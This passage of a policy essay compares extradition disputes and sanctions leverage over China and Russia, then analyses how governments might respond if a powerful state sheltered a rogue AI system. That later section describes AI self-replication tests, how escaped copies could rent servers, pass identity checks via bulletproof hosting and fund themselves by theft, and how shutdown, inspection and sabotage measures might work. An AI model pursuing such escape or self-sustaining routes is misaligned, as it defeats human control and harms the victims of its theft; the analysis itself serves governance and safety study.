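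The State Department refused to surrender Sacoolas in January 2020, saying that doing so would make diplomatic immunity almost meaningless and set a very troubling precedent. This was a fairly good argument about R, since an English court later agreed that she had been immune while she was in Britain. Dunn's family campaigned for years, and in 2022 Sacoolas pleaded guilty by video link to the lesser offence of causing death by careless driving. She received a suspended sentence and did not return for the hearing. Britain got a conviction without her surrender and without ever threatening sanctions against the United States, a close ally.

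Abu Omar's case is closer to the Russian ones. In 2003 CIA officers seized this Egyptian cleric on a street in Milan and had him flown to Egypt, where, he said, interrogators tortured him. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, nearly all for work they had done for the CIA. Prosecutors had wanted to request their extradition, but successive Italian justice ministers declined to forward the papers to Washington. The State Department's legal adviser had said publicly in 2007 that the United States would refuse any such request.

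Some of the convicted Americans were later detained abroad, as Russian hackers have been. Panama detained Robert Lady, the CIA's former chief in Milan, in 2013, but let him fly to the United States before Italy could take custody of him. Portugal arrested Sabrina de Sousa in 2015 and was about to hand her over in 2017 when Italy's president reduced her sentence.

Warren Anderson, a private businessman, was chairman of Union Carbide in December 1984, when gas from its Indian subsidiary's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Indian police arrested him when he visited the city a few days later, then released him on bail, and he left the country. India did not formally request his extradition until 2003. The United States refused the next year, saying the request did not meet the requirements of the two countries' extradition treaty.

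That may have been right, because it would have been difficult to prove that the parent company's chairman was personally to blame for the leak. But Anderson's case shows that the United States also refuses extradition for reasons other than protecting its secrets. India already had nuclear weapons by then, but they did not help it get Anderson extradited.

Democratic government is not enough to make a state surrender suspects, and Italy's ministers had no reason even to ask the United States for them. The figures from Hufbauer and colleagues suggest that democracies give way to sanctions more often. Democracies may also be more open to shame, and Dunn's parents could appeal to American journalists and politicians in a way that Marina Litvinenko could not in Moscow. These differences matter at the margin, but when the government ordered the alleged crime, the American and Russian positions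 look much alike.

An American court would at least consider extraditing an ordinary citizen who committed a murder in London and flew home, while Article 61 of Russia's constitution would protect a Russian who did the same. But many democracies also refuse to extradite their own citizens, so the rule does not distinguish them from dictatorships.

### What power adds

Weak states also refuse to extradite. Assata Shakur, convicted in New Jersey of murdering a state trooper, escaped from prison in 1979 and received asylum in Cuba in 1984. The United States asked for her return for decades, and she died in Havana in 2025. Cuba had little reason to think that giving her up would end the American embargo, in place since the early 1960s, so its position was much like that of the heavily sanctioned host in the table. It could not have been protecting military secrets.

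The Taliban, who governed one of the poorest countries in the world, refused to surrender Osama bin Laden after the Security Council demanded it in 1999. Sanctions did not change their minds. The United States and its allies drove them from power in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September.

Other weak hosts have given in. In June 2001 the Serbian government sent Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, to the UN war crimes tribunal in The Hague, a day before a conference at which donors pledged more than $1 billion to help rebuild the country. The reward was large, and Milošević was of little value to the government because his political opponents now ran it. A Russian government that regarded the GRU's operations as its predecessor's crimes might make a similar calculation.

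Cuba, the Taliban and the United States all had their own reasons to protect suspects, so power doesn't explain why a state wants to do so. Power changes the consequences of refusing to extradite. The Taliban lost their government, while the United States faced some criticism from British politicians over Sacoolas and almost none from the Italian government over the CIA officers. A strong state can keep refusing for decades without having to choose between the suspect and something it needs more.

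Power also discourages other governments from requesting extradition, which makes powerful hosts look more cooperative than they are. Italy's ministers did not want a quarrel with Washington, so the United States never had to reject a request for the CIA officers.

A powerful state can also use economic threats to protect its own people. In the early 2000s the United States threatened other countries with sanctions to make them sign treaties promising not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Morgan and colleagues count 71 cases of such threats between 2000 and 2005, more than a third of the non-trade cases in their data for those years. During the same period, US prosecutors were asking some of the same governments to surrender suspects to the United States.

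## Why sanctions lost force against China and Russia

The United States could threaten smaller countries over the International Criminal Court because it would have lost little by carrying out the threats. It has much more to lose in a dispute with China, and since 2025 it has held back penalties its officials had already prepared. Russia has less economic power over the United States than China does, but Western governments have imposed so many sanctions on it since 2022 that they have few new ones left to threaten.

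### The halted sanctions over Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that spent years inside the networks of phone companies in the United States and elsewhere. The hackers also entered the network of a US state's Army National Guard and reportedly broke into the phones of Donald Trump and his vice president, JD Vance. In January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company that it accused of taking part. The Treasury linked the company to China's Ministry of State Security but did not sanction the ministry.

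On 3 December 2025 the Financial Times, citing several American officials, reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction the ministry because it did not want to derail the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on 30 October. The newspaper also said the administration would not introduce major new export controls against China. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). Without denying the report, an American official later said the government wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security", as quoted in Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*.

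The United States has treated Russia's intelligence services differently. It has kept the FSB and the GRU under sanctions since December 2016, and it sanctioned Media Land in November 2025, while the truce with China was in force.

### How rare earths give China leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the small, powerful magnets in electric motors, smartphones and fighter jets. Several countries mine them, but refining them is difficult and dirty. China refines 91 per cent of the world's supply and makes 94 per cent of the magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), whose figures match the International Energy Agency's for 2024.

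China turns this position into leverage through export licences. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it began requiring licences to export seven of the metals. A foreign factory whose supplier cannot get a licence has to stop production when its magnets run out, as Ford did for a week at a Chicago plant that May. The magnets make up a tiny part of a car's price, so China gives up little income by withholding them, but the buyer loses a great deal because it cannot sell the car without them.

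Buyers cannot easily switch to other suppliers. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* cites a study of the 2018–19 trade conflict in which American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Replacing Chinese magnets may take longer, because somebody first has to build the refineries. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would "catch" China within ten months, but few people outside his administration seem to expect this.

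China's leverage was most visible in autumn 2025. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies, including Chinese ones, at least half-owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. Under the truce agreed about a month after the blacklist was extended, China suspended its new controls for a year, and the United States dropped the tariff threat and suspended its blacklist rule.

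China suspended its controls without repealing them, so it can bring them back whenever a suspension expires. Wu Xinbo, a Chinese academic who once advised the foreign ministry, said in September 2026 that the Americans would keep asking for magnets because they could not become independent of Chinese supplies in two months (Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*).

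Sanctions on the Ministry of State Security would have done little direct harm to the American economy, because the ministry does not trade in goods such as soya beans or magnets. But China might have retaliated by restoring its export controls.

### Other measures that Washington held back

In February 2026 the Reuters journalist Alexandra Alper reported that the administration had shelved several technology restrictions before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. The restrictions included a ban on China Telecom's American operations, limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres, and a ban on sales of TP-Link routers. After the truce, managers at the Commerce Department had told the office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia".

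The United States also delayed additions to its export blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a government committee had approved adding more than 100 companies in 2025, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. By June 2026 the administration had still not listed them, because it was wary of escalating tensions with China.

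When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments extended their trade truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. They also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). In late November China separately extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need these metals, which are not rare earths. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, but a separate ban on exports for American military use remains in force.

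The United States has sometimes acted against China despite its general restraint. In August 2026 it said it had disrupted a Chinese hacking operation that had broken into the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate (KSL's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*). In October it sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. China promised "necessary measures" but did not specify them, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The main targets were a start-up and the incubator that had funded it, so the sanctions were a much smaller provocation than sanctions on a government ministry would have been.

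Rare earths are probably not the whole explanation either. Alper's sources said a senior Commerce official had been delaying the technology restrictions for much of 2025, before the truce. In late November 2026 the United States also announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, even though China could retaliate against that too. The administration seems much more willing to risk a dispute over trade than over hacking.

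### Was the restraint a mistake?

Defenders of the restraint can point out that China agreed in return to keep rare earths flowing, buy American crops and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Alper it was logical to shelve punitive measures while seeking stability, because China had shown that it would use its leverage, and she said this "ties the president's hands."

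Sanctions on the ministry might also have achieved very little. Sanctions on the FSB and GRU did not stop Russian hacking, and the Treasury soon had to exempt some routine dealings with the FSB because American companies needed the FSB's permission to export encrypted electronics to Russia. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that the United States could still use indictments, visa restrictions and cyberattacks. He also said that earlier administrations had often avoided confronting China during economic talks. The Trump administration also avoided a confrontation in 2018, when the treasury secretary blocked sanctions over APT10.

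Pearl nevertheless thought it would be "unfortunate if this was more than a short-term, tactical decision". Nearly a year later, the United States is not known to have sanctioned the ministry. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, thinks the restraint could deepen American dependence on China. He told Alper that while the United States was trying to escape China's hold over rare earths, it was letting China gain new influence over American telecommunications, data centres and electric vehicles.

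Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* focuses more on allies, and suggests that weaker countries have little reason to confront China over hacking if the world's largest economy will not. The Philippines, for example, whose largest trading partner is China, did not officially blame Beijing after Chinese-backed hackers stole military data in 2025. The article proposes joint statements, sanctions and cyber operations by the United States and its Asian allies. Acting together would make it harder for China to punish any one of them, but it would not replace the missing magnets.

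The defenders are probably right about the sanctions on the ministry, which would have risked serious disruption for a mostly symbolic result. Their argument gets weaker each time the truce is extended. Restraint makes sense if the United States uses the time to find other suppliers. Otherwise it will face the same choice in January 2027 and again after that.

The measures that the United States halted or delayed concerned hacking, data security and military technology, not extradition, and there is no public sign that Washington offered to drop any of them in return for a suspect. Its decisions to halt or delay them are evidence that it was unwilling to accept the consequences of punishing China. How a demand for extradition would fare can only be inferred from this. If the United States will not sanction the ministry it blames for hacking its phone companies, China has little reason to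 believe it would impose much heavier sanctions to obtain one of that ministry's officers, so p in the inequality is low.

In an extreme case, an American president might still accept a shortage of magnets to punish the killers of hundreds of Americans. Good relations can also persuade a state to hand over a suspect when threats would not. China handed over the American fugitive Dan Hiers during the truce, for example, but it had no reason to protect him.

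### How China punishes the country that makes the arrest

China can also retaliate against a third country that arrests a suspect for the United States. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police at Vancouver airport detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the daughter of its founder. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians and accused them of endangering national security. They were Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat who worked for a research organisation, and Michael Spavor, who arranged visits to North Korea. In 2019 China also restricted imports of Canadian canola and meat.

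Canada said it was simply following its extradition treaty, but less than two weeks after the arrest Trump said he would intervene in Meng's case if it helped him get a trade deal with China. Beijing could then argue that the case was political. The Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, refused to exchange Meng for the two men because he thought it would endanger other Canadians.

Meng spent almost three years on bail, mostly in a large house she owned in Vancouver, while Kovrig and Spavor were in Chinese jails. In September 2021 she admitted making false statements, in an agreement with American prosecutors that let her go home without a conviction. No Canadian judge had yet decided whether to extradite her. China released both men the same day. It denied any connection between the cases, which is very hard to believe given the timing.

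Italy seems to have suffered much less for extraditing the alleged hacker Xu Zewei. It handed him over on 25 April 2026, and the government completed the case within about ten days, according to Il Foglio's *Xu Zewei estradato negli Stati Uniti, il governo italiano chiude il caso* (2026). L'Identità's *L'Italia estrada negli Usa Xu Zewei, la spia "fantasma" cinese* warned that China might retaliate against Italian exports. China protested but is not known to have arrested any Italians or restricted trade in response.

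One likely reason is that Xu was far less important than Meng. The Chinese government could lose an alleged contractor without much embarrassment, while Meng belonged to the family behind one of the country's most famous companies. Italy's speed explains less, because China had more than nine months to apply pressure while Xu was in custody. Italy also had something to gain. Bloomberg noted that the extradition might ease tensions between Trump and Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni, who had disagreed over the war with Iran.

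A Czech case from the same year looks more like the Canadian one, although it did not involve an extradition request. In January 2026 Czech police arrested Yang Yiming, a Chinese journalist, on suspicion of working for Chinese intelligence. In late June China detained a Czech businessman. A Czech news site reported that Czech intelligence services had long suspected China might seize someone to exchange for Yang (Reuters' *Czech citizen detained in China faces espionage investigation*, 2026). When China commented on the businessman's detention, it also demanded Yang's release, but the Czech foreign minister said the cases were unrelated (Reuters' *Czech court acquits and releases Chinese man accused of spying*).

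A Prague court acquitted Yang on 2 November. The judge found that he had worked with Chinese intelligence, but that the information he collected did not endanger the Czech state. Prosecutors appealed. Four days later Yang flew to Beijing because the Czech immigration police, who had not told the prosecutors, had ordered him to leave, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Czech security sources thought China might be using the businessman as a bargaining chip, but he was still in custody after Yang went home. The court's reasoning could explain the acquittal, and Yang's expired visa explains the order to leave. But if the Czech government hoped that Yang's departure would free the businessman, it let its suspect go without a promise of anything in return.

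China has power over many other foreigners on its territory. *China says US national arrested on suspected espionage* (ul Khaliq, 2026) cites a June 2026 New York Times report that about 200 Americans in China were in some form of detention or banned from leaving. They include people imprisoned for drug offences and others caught up in business disputes, so not all of them can be called hostages.

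### Why new sanctions on Russia threaten so little

Russia was already under almost 3,000 sanctions when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By 2025 Castellum.AI, a company that tracks sanctions, had counted more than 20,000. The total is higher than the number of targets because several governments may sanction the same person. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system, and restricted exports of advanced technology. The European Union banned most imports of Russian oil.

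Much of the trade that the United States could once have threatened to cut off has already disappeared. American trade in goods with Russia fell from about $36 billion in 2021 to about $3.5 billion in 2024. When Russia made the REvil arrests in January 2022, the United States still had more trade to threaten. This is consistent with the view that the threat of new sanctions influences Russia more than existing sanctions do, although the arrests may have had other causes.

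Russia has accepted heavy sanctions over its war in Ukraine, but it might not accept them to protect a hacker, because the war matters far more to Vladimir Putin. The threat of more sanctions is still weak, because governments will probably impose many of the remaining ones over Ukraine whether or not Russia extradites the hacker.

Western governments still have some options, but using them would hurt them too. Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* reports that new American sanctions on buyers of Russian oil have caused friction with China. If the United States enforced them strictly against Chinese companies, China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. The European Union could use Russia's frozen reserves to help Ukraine, but in December 2025 its leaders decided to borrow €90 billion instead, after Belgium, where most of the money is held, objected to the legal and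 financial risks.

### Could sanctions relief buy a suspect?

Relief from sanctions might tempt Russia more than another threat would, but no government is known to have offered it in return for handing over a murder suspect, an intelligence officer or a hacker. The first draft of an American peace plan, leaked in November 2025, instead proposed lifting sanctions in stages and giving everyone involved in the war a full amnesty.

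Sanctions lost force in extradition disputes with Russia mainly because Western governments have a more important use for them. They want to end the war in Ukraine or limit Russia's ability to fight it, and lifting a major sanction in exchange for a hacker would leave them with less to offer in peace talks. Even minor concessions have become part of those talks. In March 2025, Russia demanded relief for its state agricultural bank as a condition of a ceasefire in the Black Sea. Ukraine would have good reason to object if the United States gave Russia the same relief in exchange for a man who had extorted American companies.

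No single government controls all the sanctions. If the United States let a Russian bank use dollars again, European restrictions could still keep it out of much of the financial system. A 2017 American law also lets Congress review, and try to block, any significant easing of sanctions on Russia. An American negotiator could therefore promise relief and be unable to deliver it.

Russia has an old reason to doubt promises that sanctions will be lifted if it complies. In 1974 Congress denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms because the Soviet government restricted emigration, especially by Jews. Russia allowed free emigration after the Soviet collapse, but Congress did not repeal the trade restriction for Russia until 2012, in the same law that created the Magnitsky sanctions.

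Governments can bargain over individual names on a sanctions list without ending the whole policy. In March 2025, the European Union removed four living people from its list after Hungary threatened to block the list's renewal. A country could similarly offer to remove a businessman close to Putin in return for a ransomware suspect. But this might teach Russia that sheltering criminals earns concessions, and Russia would be unlikely to hand over a GRU officer to get a businessman's villa unfrozen.

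The UN sanctions on Libya were much easier to exchange for suspects than the sanctions on Russia. The Security Council sanctioned Libya largely to obtain the Lockerbie suspects, and promised to suspend the sanctions once the men arrived for trial. It did so in April 1999, on the day they reached the Netherlands. The sanctions on Russia came with no such promise, and handing over a hacker would not remove the reason for them.

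## If a powerful state sheltered a rogue AI

Unlike the human suspects in these disputes, a rogue AI could run in several data centres at once, so a government could hand over one copy and keep the rest. No government is publicly known to have faced this problem, and the extradition cases are only a rough guide to it.

Suppose copies of an AI system are running on computers in Russia, China or the United States, and neither the developer nor any lawful operator controls them. The copies are stealing money or breaking into foreign networks. Other governments ask the host state to shut the copies down, and it refuses.

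The copies could have reached the host state in several ways. A thief might have stolen the system's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or an employee might have released them. A large model's weights can fit on a single hard drive, and anyone with suitable chips can use them to run the model. The system might also have copied itself to rented servers. The host state may have had no part in any of this and may learn of it only from the complaint.

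### Can AI systems copy and sustain themselves?

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, one in half of its trials and the other in nine out of ten. But the researchers had told the models to do it and given them the tools, and the models already had access to the files. To really escape, a model would also have to find a computer to run on, pay for it and keep anyone from switching it off.

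Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests those steps separately. In April 2025 it reported that models could rent servers and copy weights out of lightly protected systems, but struggled with service providers' identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. By December 2025 two leading models succeeded in more than 60 per cent of its replication tests. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate unprompted, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

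The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a lasting loss of control but were getting better at the skills involved. Newer models are more capable, so the report probably understates what is possible now.

Much less evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to cause harm, and describes such demonstrations as "impotent". As far as is publicly known, no developer or government has confirmed that a system moved to outside computers and supported itself there for long. Losing control of a system on the developer's own machines would be serious, but the developer could still switch those machines off.

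Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that a capable AI system could use the methods of North Korea, which has made billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. The system could spend the money running copies of itself in scattered data centres. This is a forecast, but North Korea has kept stealing under heavy UN sanctions.

A state that tolerated a rogue AI would make it much easier for the AI to survive. The models in the April 2025 tests had the most trouble with identity checks and staying online, and bulletproof hosting companies such as Media Land already solve both problems for ransomware gangs.

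### Why extradition law does not apply

Extradition treaties cover persons, but existing law treats an AI system as an object, which no court can try. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but the EU never adopted it. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids recognising AI as a legal person.

Giving an AI system legal personhood would not necessarily help a requesting state. If the host state could make the system its citizen, the host could refuse extradition under the nationality exception.

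The rules on property are more useful. Article 20 of the Council of Europe's extradition convention requires a state to seize and hand over property that may be needed as evidence, as far as its own law permits, but only in connection with the extradition of a person. Mutual legal assistance treaties also let one government ask another to search premises and seize evidence. The United States has such a treaty with Russia, the one Putin cited in Helsinki, and a similar agreement with China. Both allow a government to refuse a request that would harm its security. They are mainly for criminal cases, so they are a poor basis for demanding that a host state switch off every copy of a program.

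A better basis is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In 2015 a UN group of experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, endorsed a similar but voluntary norm for computer attacks. The host's easiest defence is to say that it does not know about the acts, so the accuser needs strong evidence.

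### What other governments could demand

Without extradition, a requesting state could ask the host to do four things.

| Demand | What the host would have to do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Find every copy on its territory, stop it and erase the stored files | Whether it missed a copy or kept one |
| Seize | Take the computers and storage into custody | Whether its own agencies then use the system |
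| Inspect | Admit foreign experts to its data centres | What is running at sites they don't visit |
| Hand over | Give up the computers or a copy of the weights | Whether other copies exist |

Shutdown is probably the easiest demand for a host state to accept. Its own police could do the work quietly, and the government could present it as ordinary law enforcement, as Russia did with the REvil arrests. But somebody could later restart a copy from its stored files, and erasing those files would destroy evidence of where the system came from and what it did.

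Seizing the AI preserves the evidence but gives the host state's security services possession of the system. If they learned to direct it, they could claim to be its legal operator under the host's law, and other countries would then face state hacking rather than a rogue AI.

Any powerful state would find it hard to accept foreign inspectors. Data centres hold the secrets of many customers unconnected to the dispute, and sometimes military secrets. A host would also worry that inspectors from a rival country were there partly to count its chips.

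Handing over a rogue AI's weights achieves much less than surrendering a suspect, because the host state still has the AI unless it also erases its own copies. The host may also refuse for fear of giving a rival a valuable system, unless the rival's own developer built it.

The closest equivalent to surrendering a suspect is therefore a shutdown that outsiders can verify, which requires some form of inspection. A requesting state would probably do best to ask for a shutdown first and offer technical help, because the host could agree to that without admitting anything.

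### How the instruments compare

A government could still send a formal request or accuse the host in public. Proving the accusation might be harder than in the hacking cases, because investigators would have to show that the attacks originated on computers in the host state and that no person was directing them. The host could reply that the culprits were ordinary criminals using AI, and might sincerely believe it. Finding the developer's weights on the computers would be strong evidence, but investigators would need access to look for them.

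A public accusation would be useful even if the host ignored it. Other countries could block the system's traffic, and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges could watch for its payments.

Prosecutors can charge people who rent servers to a rogue AI, launder its money or replace its broken equipment, though they cannot usefully indict the software itself. These helpers can be arrested when they travel, as Obrezko was after the FBI linked him to payments for a server. But such arrests can take years, and copying the AI's weights may take only hours.

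Third-country arrest has no clear equivalent for the software itself. Arresting a suspect abroad takes that person out of the host state's reach. Police could seize servers in a friendly country if a copy happened to be running there, but the host would still have its own copy. Investigators might also lure a system onto computers they controlled, much as the FBI lured Xu Yanjun to Belgium. They would learn a lot about how it worked, but the other copies would keep running.

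Trading for the system would be risky for a similar reason. The government that received the rogue AI could not tell whether other copies remained.

Cost and credibility would limit sanctions here, as they do in the inequality for human suspects. But a rogue AI would continue to cause damage after the host refused, so the requesting state would have a stronger reason to carry out its threat and keep the sanctions in place. That might make the threat more believable, but it would not lower the cost of sanctioning China, whose magnets would still be hard to replace.

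Chips are a more specific target. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

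These restrictions are about competition between the two countries, but they show what the United States could do to a host. It could make new chips scarce and cut off access to rented chips in third countries. It could not disable the chips already in the host's data centres, and a handful of copies of the AI would need only a small share of them. China could also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

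### Would the host protect it?

A state might well protect a rogue AI that was useful to it. Russia tolerates ransomware gangs that mostly attack foreigners, and a state might similarly tolerate an AI that stole from foreign banks. The AI might bring in money or intelligence, or be worth studying because it came from a more advanced foreign laboratory. The state could also deny responsibility, since it had neither built the AI nor ordered the attacks.

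The sheltering state might also distrust the accuser. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. After hearing this, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American demand to shut down an AI system was meant to protect that lead.

The argument for cooperation is that a rogue AI may also endanger its host. A ransomware gang has leaders whom the FSB can threaten or arrest, and who know not to attack Russian hospitals. Perhaps nobody could restrain a rogue AI this way. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that loses control of its AI puts every other state at risk. On this view, even rivals have good reason to cooperate, as they do when they share warnings about an epidemic.

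However, they also warn that competition could make officials reckless. A government that feared falling behind a rival might accept a greater than ten per cent risk of losing control. A host in that position could recognise the danger and keep the system anyway, hoping to contain it.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell which argument fits a particular host. Protection would look more likely if

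- the attacks consistently spared the host's own networks,
- its companies or agencies were buying what the system stole,
- it refused to look at technical evidence,
- or it moved the computers to military sites.

Cooperation would look more likely if the AI had damaged the host's own banks or power supply, if the host had already shut down some copies without being asked, or if the host's own scientists confirmed the accusation. A government that has reported losing control of its own systems is also more likely to believe another government that reports the same.

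Both arguments may be right at different times. Once a system is doing obvious damage in the host country, most governments would probably try to stop it. But early on, when there are few copies and shutdown is easiest, the system may seem harmless and even profitable to its host. The host government may also be divided. A security service that benefits from the system could be advising the president while the finance ministry deals with the losses.

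### If the host were the United States

The state sheltering a rogue AI might well be the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, compared with about 15 per cent for China. The estimate left out many machines, but it suggests that an AI looking for chips would find most of them in the United States. Donald Trump wants to keep them there, and in November 2026 he announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

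The simplest case is a rogue AI on an American company's servers in the United States, where a complaint would probably work and no government would need to make threats. The company can close a customer's account under its own terms of service, and would have strong reason to do so if the customer turned out to be a runaway program. The FBI could also obtain warrants for the servers.

A dispute is more likely over a system that an American company still runs and claims to control, but that foreign governments consider rogue. Those governments would be asking the United States to switch off a valuable product based on evidence the company disputed. Foreign inspectors would want to enter buildings that hold American military and commercial secrets. How Washington handled the cases of Anne Sacoolas and the CIA officers convicted in Italy suggests that it would refuse.

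Trump's general views suggest the same, since he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some members of Congress disagree with him, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for a pause in advanced AI development. But she was addressing American voters about American companies, and it is unclear how many of her colleagues would support a shutdown that Beijing demanded.

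If the United States sheltered a rogue AI, other countries would have very little leverage. Most of them rely on American cloud services, so cutting ties could also cut off their own hospitals and banks from those services. China could restrict rare earth exports again, but the United States might consider the AI company more important than the magnets made from them.

### Emergency shutdown and international agreements

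Some researchers want governments to prepare for a shutdown before they need one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the technical measures a coordinated halt would require and rates how ready each one is. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous.

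They give high grades to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting what a data centre can do, for example with switches that disable its chips. A high grade means that no technical obstacle remains. They give low grades to chips that report their own location and to software that monitors what the chips are used for. Most of the plans they assess depend partly on measures with low grades.

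One such measure, building a model that runs only on specific hardware, would be especially helpful against a host state because stolen weights would be useless without that hardware. The idea lacks even a working prototype, according to their grading.

In one proposed plan, governments do little until AI has already caused substantial harm. They then deal with the emergency and set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips, which they either switch off or restrict to approved work. Ordinary consumer computers would preferably be exempt, but the exemption might have to end if advanced models had already spread, as they would have in the case of a rogue AI.

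Another plan would stop the production of advanced AI chips. Only dozens of factories make them, and rivals could easily check whether those factories were idle. But the plan would do nothing about chips already in use, so it might keep a rogue system from growing without stopping its attacks.

These measures work best before a system escapes. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require far more invasive measures and "may not be possible at all". Several of the measures would also give governments considerable power to watch what people do with computers, and a government could abuse that power even if there were no rogue AI.

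International agreements could require states to use these powers. Barnett and his co-authors discuss an earlier proposal for a treaty that would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for two decades. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary halts would last, because armed forces want the same abilities that make AI dangerous and nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped.

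A narrower treaty on rogue AI might borrow from the extradite-or-prosecute rule and require any state that refuses to admit inspectors to shut the system down itself and report the result. No such treaty exists, and it would share that rule's weakness, because the state accused of sheltering the system would report on its own compliance. Still, governments may accept a duty to deal with systems that nobody controls more readily than a limit on their own research.

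### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a harsher method. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if a rival makes a dangerous bid for AI dominance, a state can sabotage the project. It might secretly disrupt the training of a new model or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. If every powerful state expects sabotage, none should dare to make such a bid.

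They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to say clearly which actions would bring which responses, be more open about their data centres, and build them far from cities.

The proposal has attracted several objections. A state may not be able to tell how close a rival is to a breakthrough, so it could attack too late or hit a harmless project. The rival may move its work underground, spread it across many sites, or restart from backups after an attack. Above all, an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Nobody can be sure that sabotage would work, whereas a nuclear war would almost certainly cause destruction once it started.

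Supporters can answer that sabotage does not have to be certain to work or permanent, because even a delay gives governments time to negotiate. A state might also accept the risk of war if it believed the alternative was permanent domination by a rival or a loss of control that threatened everyone. This is plausible, but it depends on leaders sharing that belief while the evidence is still unclear.

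MAIM fits a sheltered rogue AI less well than it fits a national project. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips in a few large, visible sites, but running a copy takes far fewer chips, which could be almost anywhere. Bombing one data centre could destroy only the copies inside it, and could convince the host state that its accuser was more dangerous than the AI.

MAIM also has a different purpose, which is to deter a state from starting something. A government that threatened the host's own AI projects unless it shut down a rogue system would be trying to compel the host to act, and the host would have to give way publicly. A covert cyberattack on the servers would avoid that problem, because it would not need the host's consent and both governments could pretend nothing had happened. It is probably the most realistic form of sabotage here, but it would work only if the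 attacker knew where all the copies were.

Wang has become more worried about control. In an essay published on 22 November 2026, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times more capable than people, VOA reported. If he is right, threatening a host with sabotage may not be enough, because the host could be willing to comply but unable to.

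### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun setting up a way to warn each other about AI incidents. In September 2026, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the countries' first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

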